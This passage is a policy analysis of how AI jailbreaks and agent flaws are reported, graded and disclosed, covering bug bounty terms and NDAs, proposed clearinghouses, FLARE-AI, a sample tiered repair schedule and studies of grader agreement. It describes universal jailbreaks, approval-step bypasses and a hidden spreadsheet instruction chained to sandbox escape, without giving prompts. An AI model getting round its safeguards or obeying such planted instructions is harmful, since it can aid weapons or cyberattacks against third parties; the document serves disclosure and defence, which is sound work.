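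| Anthropic | Bug bounty for biological jailbreaks | The same |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, without payment |
| Anthropic | E-mail address for other jailbreaks | No reward |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | No guarantee of action |
| Meta | No route named; its security programme excludes jailbreaks | — |
| SpaceXAI | Safety e-mail address | Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply |

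Gleave and Barton-Cooper also say that a researcher outside the bug bounties has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak concerning weapons of mass destruction. This claim seems too strong in Anthropic's case. In its public bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an e-mail address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. It promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but doesn't make clear whether this covers jailbreaks sent to that address. Piao and colleagues found that in 2025 OpenAI also had an alternative channel for AI issues, though it offered no rewards there.

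Piao and colleagues considered Google and Meta to be among the nine companies most supportive of AI flaw reports. Both companies excluded jailbreaks, but this is consistent with that assessment because they invited reports of other AI flaws, such as attacks that change a victim's data.

A vendor that accepts reports of code execution can still reject some of them. For example, Anthropic's coding agent has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible for this. It is also working on a broader fix for flaws that bypass the agent's approval step, and warns finders that it will probably close reports covered by that work as duplicates. A finder who disagrees can take the case to CERT/CC.

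Finders may also not know which company to tell. Many applications use another company's model, which the application's vendor can't repair. Piao and colleagues recommend that such vendors either forward reports to the model's developer or say publicly whose model they use. Otherwise, a repair deadline could run out while the report sits with a company that can't fix the flaw.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

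Google gave two reasons in the policy that Piao and colleagues quote: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. The first is a sound reason for not calling a jailbreak a security vulnerability, but it does not cover harm to people outside the session, such as the victims of a weapon the user builds with the model's help.

The second reason resembles Google's argument about long-term repair work, which Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute. If the supply of jailbreaks is endless, Google has good reason not to pay for each one. But it could accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks, and use the reports to decide which techniques to block first.

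Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried the routes that Google offers instead. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. On the legal form, Google asks why the content is unlawful in the user's country and warns that it may take no action. Neither route has a place to describe the technique, so Google might learn that one answer was harmful without learning how to prevent similar ones.

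### Confidentiality agreements

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, but Anthropic was about to test one, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The current version, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a model with Anthropic's latest classifiers, along with a set of harmful questions to try on it.

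In return, they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, so the embargo has no end date. Anthropic may publish what they submit.

The NDA can also prevent participants from warning other companies. Gleave and Barton-Cooper find it unclear whether a participant whose jailbreak works on another company's model may tell that company. For security vulnerabilities, by contrast, Anthropic asks finders in its responsible disclosure policy to send separate reports to every affected AI organisation.

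The cyber programme that Anthropic opened in July 2026 has nearly opposite terms, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, report it to other affected vendors, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that outside pressure explains the difference better than severity does, because the export controls gave Anthropic an urgent reason to show that it had a credible process.

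The timing supports them, but software security and biology also differ in a practical way. If a jailbroken model finds a software vulnerability, the software's developer can fix it. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of such vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. No software update can protect people from a pathogen, so publishing a biological jailbreak helps the people at risk much less.

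Developers' main argument for secrecy is that published details could help attackers before a fix is ready. Gleave and Barton-Cooper agree that this is a serious risk. Secrecy can also be useful after the fix if the technique still partly works.

Finders can still disclose some information despite these risks. Gleave and Barton-Cooper would have NDAs cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. Even a general description might help a skilled attacker, so for the worst jailbreaks the public might be told only the severity and how long the repair took, which is still more than it learns now.

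Strict NDAs may also drive away some of the people developers most want to hear from. Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote a forum user who was interested in OpenAI's biological bug bounty for GPT-5.5 but thought the NDA "a lot to ask". This is only an anecdote, but they also report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead, which gives developers no time to fix the flaws first.

A vendor can control the publication date without an NDA. In its public bug bounty policy, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for giving that permission. Researchers could reasonably ask for a fixed publication date, like the one Anthropic sets when it reports flaws in other people's software.

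### Vendors as graders

In the biological bug bounty, Anthropic decides which jailbreaks reveal enough to count, using its "sole criteria and discretion", and sets the reward with an internal rubric. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that OpenAI also grades against a rubric that finders can't see. A finder who thinks the grade is too low therefore can't show which criterion the vendor misapplied. Gleave says that even when FAR.AI reports a finding, developers decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act on it.

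Some vendors publish their severity criteria. Piao and colleagues found severity frameworks for AI flaws at four of the nine most supportive companies, including Microsoft, though Microsoft doesn't grade harmful text. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks is also public, so an outsider can check the scoring, but Anthropic names no outside grader and offers no appeal.

Vendors have reasons to give flaws low grades. They like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, and a high grade weakens that claim. Legal scholars also warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that this fear may explain why some reports get no answer, but they have no direct evidence, and a finder couldn't tell whether the cause was fear or understaffing. Tiered deadlines could strengthen the incentive to grade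 low, because missing a deadline on a flaw that the vendor itself graded critical would look particularly bad in court.

Finders have the opposite incentive, because a higher grade usually brings them more money and credit. A vendor that doubts a finder's grade may therefore be acting in good faith, and the finder's grade would be no more neutral than the vendor's.

As a first step, Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for a subject expert to apply. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and published statistics would show how often it did so. Developers would need to edit a biological rubric carefully before publishing it, because an attacker could learn what to ask for from a list of the details that earn the highest grade.

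### Proposals for an outside grader

For the longer term, Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, verify submitters' identities, and grade every jailbreak against one rubric written with input from the developers. Outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were really dangerous. The clearinghouse would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Once the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish.

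Because the participating developers would fund the rewards, a large developer could compromise the clearinghouse's independence by threatening to leave over a grade. A developer could also refuse to join. SpaceXAI, which ignored Barton-Cooper's e-mail, could ignore one from a clearinghouse too.

CNAS would have two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on models across the industry. They would then grade it, coordinate information sharing within the government, and authorise publication. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

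The testing across models would make it much easier to work out whom to warn, and the government has powers that a private clearinghouse lacks. But CNAS doesn't explain how a finder or developer could challenge a grade, or what would happen if a researcher published without authorisation. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so it may have its own uses for a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks. Developers and finders outside the United States might be reluctant to send the agency their reports.

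Academic researchers have proposed a system that covers more than jailbreaks. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued for extending coordinated disclosure beyond security vulnerabilities, with an independent panel to decide disputed reports. This panel is the closest any of these proposals comes to a court of appeal. Longpre and colleagues developed the idea the next year in a plan that Stanford CRFM summarises in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). It consists of standard reports, legal protection and rewards for finders, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send reports to everyone affected.

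The proposed center would mainly help route and triage reports. It could make sure a second vendor heard about a shared jailbreak, but routing a report would not let it change the first vendor's grade or deadline. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* reported that the team was in talks with partners about a pilot and planned to build a prototype website for reports.

### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

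In July 2026 the team released a working demonstration of the reporting system, called FLARE-AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, only three of which allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but to identify the model, most asked only for its name. Developers also need its version and whether the finder used a website, an API or another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

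A finder who wants to warn everyone must fill in many forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. One volunteer working alone would therefore struggle to meet a 24-hour warning deadline.

FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. The finder first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the website directs the finder to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the finder completes at least six fields, and the website produces a standard report that other software can read. The website suggests recipients based on the affected model, but the finder decides who receives the report.

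One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the report enters VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating software vulnerabilities. Staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review it. If they think it warrants action, they contact the affected vendors and can issue a CVE identifier and a public note.

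When FLARE-AI was released, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from the website, although the researchers were working to add more. Security researchers had tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. These trials helped improve the form but couldn't show whether FLARE-AI led to faster repairs, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

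The table compares the three proposals that deal most directly with grading and disclosure. A dash means that the proposal names no procedure.

| Proposal | Who grades | Who hears appeals | Who gets the report | What happens if the vendor is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists | — | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | The finder can publish after the embargo |
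| CNAS | CAISI and the NSA | — | US government agencies, and the public if authorised | The government can restrict access to the model |
| FLARE-AI with CERT/CC | Each recipient | — | Recipients chosen by the finder, then vendors contacted by CERT/CC | CERT/CC can publish after 45 days |

### Enforcing a deadline without publishing the jailbreak

Only CERT/CC already has a fixed deadline, the 45 days it applied to Time Bandit, but that deadline doesn't depend on severity. A vendor should contain a chemical weapons jailbreak in less than 45 days, and if the jailbreak still works after that time, it may be too soon to publish it.

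The clearinghouse would also rely on the threat of publication. Publishing a dangerous jailbreak could do more harm than the vendor's delay, and a vendor that knows this may not take the threat seriously. The government can act without publishing, but so far it has enforced its view of a jailbreak only once, with the export controls that took Fable 5 away from every customer.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest a milder form of pressure that doesn't reveal the technique. They want the clearinghouse to publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long they took to repair. The clearinghouse could go further and name a vendor on the day it misses a deadline, giving the grade and the number of days but no prompt. This might encourage attackers to look for the unrepaired jailbreak, but they already have little reason to doubt that one exists, because FAR.AI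 has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. Customers and regulators would learn which vendors were slow to repair jailbreaks.

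## Arguments for and against tiers, tested on a sample schedule

People can publicly name a vendor for missing a deadline only if a deadline exists. The schedule below places every kind of AI flaw in one set of tiers. It is an illustration for testing the arguments, and nobody has adopted it as a standard.

| Tier | Which flaws | Mitigation begins | Repair | Technical details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
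| Urgent | Could contribute to deaths, or lets an outsider control other people's machines without their help | Within 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days after repair |
| High | Could do serious harm, but only to a few people or with a victim's help | No set time | 30 days | By agreement |
| Ordinary | Could do limited harm | No set time | 90 days | By agreement |
| Recorded | Does little or no harm | No set time | No deadline | By agreement |

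The repair periods run from the day of the report. The vendor grades a new flaw by the worst outcome not yet ruled out, and may lower the grade later. Any flaw known to be exploited moves up to Urgent. For a jailbreak, "repair" means passing an agreed test.

### Six flaws on the schedule

| Flaw | Tier | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that produces offensive language | Recorded | Known use would move it to Urgent |
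| Universal jailbreak giving grave cyber or biological help, hosted model | Urgent | Publication may come too soon |
| The same jailbreak, open-weight model | Urgent | The developer can't repair existing copies |
| Code execution in a disposable sandbox | Recorded, once tests show that commands can't escape | Nobody has to check it again |
| Code execution without user interaction in a coding agent | Urgent | Seven days may be too short for a sound patch |
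| Agent-server flaw with a CVSS score of 6.5, under attack | Urgent, previously Ordinary | Defenders wait for details that attackers already have |

The offensive jailbreak belongs in the Recorded tier. But people start using such a prompt the day someone posts it, so the exploitation rule would require the vendor to treat swearing as an emergency. The rule makes sense for software vulnerabilities because exploiting one always means attacking somebody. For jailbreaks, it should apply only to misuse that has done serious harm or plausibly could.

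For the **universal jailbreak in a hosted model**, the vendor can meet the 24-hour deadline by blocking the whole subject for a few days. The seven-day repair deadline is ambitious. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 less than three weeks after Amazon's report, but that classifier addressed only a narrow bypass. The schedule is weakest on the publication date. If the jailbreak helps with cyberattacks, publishing 30 days after the repair may be acceptable, provided the technique also fails on other vendors' models. If it helps with biological weapons, the finder should publish only the grade and the repair time.

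When the same jailbreak works on an open-weight model, the developer can't meet the seven-day deadline for copies that people have already downloaded. The 30 days before publication never start if only a full repair counts, but if a corrected release is enough, the details come out while every old copy is still vulnerable. The severity grade is also debatable, because anyone who can run an uncensored copy of the model doesn't need the jailbreak, and a scale based on capability gain might therefore rate it at zero. The schedule also lacks a deadline for issuing a warning, which matters most when nobody can fully repair the flaw.

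The **sandbox flaw** starts in a higher tier and drops to Recorded when tests show that the commands can't escape the sandbox. The vendor then has no set date for retesting, even if it later connects the sandbox to the internet.

The coding agent belongs in the Urgent tier, but Cursor and Microsoft each took more than three weeks to make comparable repairs, and may still have left gaps. A seven-day limit would probably lead to more faulty patches. An effective containment measure, such as switching off the dangerous feature, should therefore count as meeting the deadline until the permanent fix is ready.

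The agent-server flaw shows why exploitation should count, since its score alone would give the vendor 90 days. But giving the vendor seven days from the start of attacks should never extend the original deadline. If attacks began on day 85, the new deadline would be day 92, so the original day 90 should apply. The 30 days of secrecy should also be dropped in this case, because administrators need the details to look for break-ins.

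### What ranking the repairs achieves

The main argument for tiers is that vendors have too few engineers to repair everything at once. Suppose ten flaws arrive on the same day and one team needs a week to repair each. One flaw causes 100 units of harm per week until it is repaired, and each of the other nine causes one unit per week. If the team repairs them in random order, the total harm averages about 600 units. If it starts with the most harmful one, the total is 154.

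Deadlines based on the kind of flaw would not have the same effect, because flaws of one kind vary so much in severity. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) rates eight prompt injection attacks on an older OWASP scale. Two were Medium, four were High and two were Critical.

With tiers, finders and governments also know what to expect. A researcher who knows that a repair is due in 30 days can plan when to publish and can tell when the vendor is late. In the Fable 5 affair, officials would have known from a published schedule that mitigation had to begin within a day, and Anthropic would have known that it had a week for the repair. The two sides would still have disagreed about the grade, but the rule about the worst outcome would have required Anthropic to work on the bypass while they argued. That might have made the government less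 inclined to demand the model's withdrawal.

### How far graders agree

The schedule sets each deadline by the flaw's severity grade, so if two competent people would grade the same flaw differently, its deadline depends on who happens to grade it.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. One flaw, in the document reader Adobe Acrobat, was triggered by a malformed file, much like the one in the photo viewer. About 60% of scorers called the attack local and 40% said it came over the network. Another flaw ran an attacker's code in the browser of anyone who visited a certain web page. For this one, 58% said the attack required user interaction, and most of the others said it did not. Scorers of agent flaws face the same difficulty when deciding whether asking an agent to read a bug report counts as user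 interaction.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Depending on the flaw, about 35% to 55% of the repeated grades changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but around 30% of the participants had never read it.

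These results probably overstate the problem in daily work. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced scorers found contentious. Participants also scored alone, whereas coworkers often review scores at work. A disagreement changes a deadline only if it moves the flaw into a different tier. For example, changing "local" to "network" would leave the Copilot flaw in the high band. Most participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

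Studies of jailbreaks suggest that people agree more on an overall verdict than on the reasons for it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers judged the same 40 answers. Their reliability score was 0.88 for whether an answer was unsafe, but only 0.54 for "legitimization" (roughly, whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable) and 0.63 for "enablement" (whether it helps someone carry the act out). This is a concern for Anthropic's draft scale, which adds separate judgments into a grade without an overall verdict first.

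High agreement can also mislead if most cases are easy. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts agreed on 93% of 700 randomly chosen jailbreak results. The raters in *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) agreed in only 65.7% of cases, with a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.533. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they agreed in 83.4% of cases, but alpha was only 0.439, probably because nearly all of that model's answers were harmless. Raters could therefore agree most of the time without being good at spotting the exceptions.

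Disputes over deadlines will mostly concern the hard cases, where agreement is worst. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an automated grader that judged each answer five times. A human annotator agreed with the grader 79% of the time when its five judgments were unanimous, but only 56% of the time, no better than chance, when they were split. When the annotator labeled answers again after an interval, 93% of the labels matched the earlier ones. That compares well with the CVSS scorers, although a yes-or-no label is easier to repeat than a score built from eight questions.

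Vendors and finders will often use automated graders, which define success in different ways. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six of them with human labels and finds that the choice of grader is an important source of variation. A repair test for a jailbreak should therefore specify the grader as well as the prompts and the maximum success rate.

Most of this research is about whether a jailbreak worked. Agreeing on one of five severity levels is probably harder, but clear written criteria can help. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two AI models graded the severity of errors in clinical notes without written criteria. They agreed in 66% of cases, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.177. A different pair of models with a detailed rubric had a kappa of 0.662, though the rubric may not explain the whole gain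 because the models also changed. The rubric also made the models grade more severely, which could put too many flaws in an Urgent tier.

Imperfect grades can still be useful. In the example with ten flaws, suppose the grader identifies the grave flaw only half the time, and otherwise puts a minor one first and leaves the rest in random order. The harm then averages about 400 units, a third less than with no grades, but in some very bad outcomes the grave flaw still waits for months. If two graders disagree, the vendor can limit this risk by working to the shorter deadline until they resolve the disagreement.

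### Severity and the likelihood of attack

Even a reliable severity score may do little to help a vendor predict which flaws attackers will use. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested this by comparing flaws that attackers had used with similar flaws drawn at random, much as doctors in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing cancer patients with similar people who did not have the disease.

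An earlier version of the work, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), reports that the security company Symantec had seen attacks on 1,277 flaws, while the National Vulnerability Database listed almost 50,000. About one in five of the attacked flaws had a CVSS score below 6. The table shows how often Symantec had recorded attacks on flaws in three matched samples.

| Source of the sample | Attacked, score of 6 or more | Attacked, score below 6 |
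|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database | 48 of 960 (5%) | 4 of 289 (1.4%) |
| Flaws with public attack code | 104 of 878 (11.8%) | 3 of 235 (1.3%) |
| Flaws in attack kits sold to criminals | 76 of 93 (81.7%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

A company that rushed to repair every flaw in the first sample with a score of 6 or more would have made 20 repairs for each flaw that attackers used. Resilient Cyber cites research that equates choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone with choosing them at random. The table supports a milder verdict, since the higher-scoring flaws in the first sample were more than three times as likely to be under attack. But a criminal market for the attack was a far better sign of danger than the score. The data are old, and Symantec's records would have missed many attacks aimed at a single organisation.

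The objection is decisive against a schedule that uses only CVSS scores. It has less force against tiers in general, because a schedule can account for the likelihood of attack separately, as CISA's current directive does. The sample schedule does this by moving exploited flaws up to Urgent, but only after someone has been attacked. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) could give earlier warning because it estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that rely on EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS-based methods require. But EPSS rates flaws by their CVE identifiers, which most jailbreaks don't have.

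### Minor flaws that combine

An attacker can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. In *Security Stagflation*, Atkinson, chief information security officer at the non-profit Center for Internet Security, argues that this is becoming more common because AI can search through combinations that people rarely have time to examine. He points out that CVSS rates the individual flaws but not the combination.

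The disposable sandbox could become part of an attack chain. In April 2026, researchers at the security firm Theori published Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It gives full control of a machine to anyone who can already run ordinary programs on it. *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), Public PoC for Linux Kernel LPE Across Mainstream Distros* (NewMaxx, 2026) also lists escape from containers, a common type of sandbox, among the flaw's effects. If the chatbot's sandbox were such a container on an unpatched machine, a hidden instruction in a spreadsheet could lead to control of the vendor's server. The sandbox flaw would then no longer belong in the Recorded tier, even though nobody had changed the chatbot.

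Graders may miss such combinations even when they agree with one another. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three AI models graded agents' actions on a severity scale. Their agreement was very high (alpha = 0.91), but all three underrated every chain in which a later step made an earlier action worse. They identified the worst single action, such as sending data to an outsider, but did not account for what followed from it.

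A schedule can deal with this by giving each flaw the tier of the worst combination that anyone has demonstrated. The Urgent deadline would apply first to whichever part is quickest to fix, here by updating the kernel or moving the sandbox to an isolated machine. Counting only demonstrated combinations is sensible because almost any flaw would be Urgent if the vendor had to count every combination it could imagine. Vendors would still be unprepared for combinations that only an attacker has found, which is a good reason to repair minor flaws eventually.

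### Flaws left in the lower tiers

Under a tiered schedule, some lesser flaws may never be repaired. Suppose a team can repair 20 flaws a month. If five grave flaws and ten lesser ones arrive each month, it can repair them all. If AI doubles the number of reports, the team repairs all ten grave flaws but only ten of the 20 lesser ones. After a year, 120 lesser flaws are waiting, and a new one has to wait another year, well past the 90-day deadline for Ordinary flaws.

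Abolishing the tiers would not help this team. It would still have a backlog of 120 flaws after a year, and a new flaw would wait about six months for repair regardless of severity. The backlog can shrink only if the team repairs more flaws or fewer new ones come in.

The National Vulnerability Database already has a bottom tier without a deadline. Its staff add severity scores and other information to CVE records. According to Atkinson, they processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 they have given priority to flaws that attackers are known to use, software used by the federal government, and other critical software, while all other records get the lowest priority and no deadline. A vendor that relies on the database for severity scores may therefore have to score many flaws itself.

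Atkinson would let organisations postpone repairing a flaw only if they name a person responsible for it, write down what protects users in the meantime, and set an expiry date for the postponement. If attack code appears or attackers start using the flaw, the organisation would have to reconsider at once. These conditions would fix the main weakness of the Recorded tier. A vendor could review its recorded jailbreaks whenever it releases a new model, and its recorded sandbox flaws whenever it changes what the sandbox can reach.

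Finders can also apply some pressure by publishing, because publishing a flaw in the lower tiers poses little risk to anyone. The sample schedule would be better if it let finders publish Ordinary flaws after 90 days and Recorded ones immediately, as long as the flaw isn't part of a known chain.

### One deadline for every flaw

A single deadline avoids disputes over severity grades. Vendors often grade their own flaws, but with one deadline they can't gain time by calling a flaw minor. Minor flaws also get a disclosure date, and small teams don't need to study a scoring manual.

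A uniform deadline suits Project Zero, which sets only publication dates, and only for flaws it has chosen to look for. Large AI vendors receive a much wider range of reports. A 90-day deadline for everything could leave a chemical weapons jailbreak open for three months, while a seven-day deadline would make engineers work weekends to fix jailbreaks that only get a model to swear. Even Project Zero has a separate deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so in practice it has two tiers, although it doesn't need a severity score to tell them apart.

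Each added tier creates another border to argue about, and the sample schedule has three. A simpler version would have an Urgent tier and a 90-day limit for everything else. The vendor would treat a flaw as Urgent if the answer to any of three questions was yes:

- Can an outsider run commands beyond a sandbox without the victim's help?
- Could the model's answers contribute to deaths?
- Are attackers already using the flaw to do serious harm?

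An outsider could check these answers more easily than a total of four scores. But mid-severity flaws would get more time than they should. The Copilot flaw, for example, would get a 90-day deadline if asking the assistant a question counts as helping the attacker, although Microsoft made a first repair in half that time. The simpler version still seems better for a vendor just starting to accept jailbreak reports, because a long argument over the grade can easily use up the days that a middle tier would save.

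### The 2026 dispute over long windows

A 90-day limit relies on a flaw staying secret for most of that time, whether there are two tiers or four. In 2026, open-source developers began to doubt that this was realistic. Several experienced maintainers on the open-source security list agreed with Jeremy Stanley that embargoes for AI-found flaws might be pointless. Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that he was increasingly treating such flaws as already public. In the same thread, Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to add a fix to the kernel. In May, Alan Coopersmith (2026) wrote that maintainers of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree.

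The table uses the earlier harm calculation to show how faster rediscovery changes the chance that attackers find a flaw on their own before the private period ends. It compares an average discovery time of 100 days with one of ten.

| Private period | Average of 100 days | Average of 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 50% |
| 30 days | 26% | 95% |
| 90 days | 59% | Over 99% |

If attackers need only ten days to find a flaw, a 30-day or 90-day embargo is almost useless by the end. But publishing on the first day would be worse for anyone who can't protect themselves without a patch, because attackers would learn of the flaw immediately. Fast rediscovery is mainly a reason to repair flaws and warn people sooner. The duplicate reports are also indirect evidence of how quickly attackers find flaws, since they come from people who reported what they found, and the Linux kernel probably attracts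 more searchers than most software.

Measured attack times support the same conclusion. Atkinson cites an estimate from Google's *M-Trends 2026* report that exploitation begins seven days before the patch on average. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months can make the average negative, so the typical flaw may be quite different. A shorter publication deadline also wouldn't prevent attacks that begin before anyone has reported the flaw. The March 2026 Langflow flaw, which attackers tried to exploit within a day of its advisory, is a better guide to attacks that follow disclosure.

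Copy Fail's history is more complicated. Techzine reports that kernel developers added the fix to the public code on 1 April. The details came out on 29 April, with a short attack script that worked on several major versions of Linux. By 4 May, CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers had four weeks to work out the flaw from the patch, but CISA listed it only after the details were published. One case can't settle the matter, but it suggests that attackers don't always work out a flaw from its patch right away, especially when nobody labels the patch as a security fix.

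A shorter window would not have solved the main problem with Copy Fail either. According to Techzine, nobody had told the private mailing list for organisations that package Linux, so those organisations had no chance to prepare updates before the attack script appeared. The kernel's security team doesn't normally use that list. Kroah-Hartman wrote in *CVE-2026-31431* that the team had worked this way, with some exceptions, almost since it began in 2005. A private warning two weeks before publication would have fitted the list's 14-day limit.

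Copy Fail also shows that the sample schedule is ambiguous about when the 30 days before publication start. If they start when the developers correct the original code, the details could have appeared on 1 May, only two days later than they did, and many users would still have had no update to install. The period should start when users can get the update.

Some developers on the list objected that shortening the deadlines doesn't make anyone fix flaws faster. Dahlman wrote that even on simple tests, language models produce code that is both correct and secure only about half the time. Another participant suggested that finders who publish immediately should at least use their AI to supply a patch. Brian May (2026) warned that a simple patch can look good and hide a serious security problem. His example was a 2006 change to the encryption software in Debian, a version of Linux, that made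 the keys it generated easy to guess.

Other evidence supports the objection. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest held in 2025, seven automated systems found 18 unknown flaws in real software but produced patches for only 11, according to Atkinson. He also cites Anthropic's first report on Project Glasswing, in which partners use the company's Mythos model to find flaws. By May 2026, developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. The programme was only weeks old, so that share should rise. But even when AI writes a patch in minutes, people have to test it, schedule a release and get users to install it.

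The evidence of rapid rediscovery favours short deadlines, but the shortage of people to make repairs limits how many flaws can have them. Tiers are a reasonable answer to both problems if few flaws need the fastest tier. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, expects about 181 new CVE records a day in 2026. It estimates that only about 7% of the year's flaws are under attack or have more than a 10% chance of attack according to EPSS. That would be about 13 a day across the software industry, which looks manageable. Atkinson accepts the figure but replies that triage would then be short of people, since somebody has to examine all 181 to find the 13.
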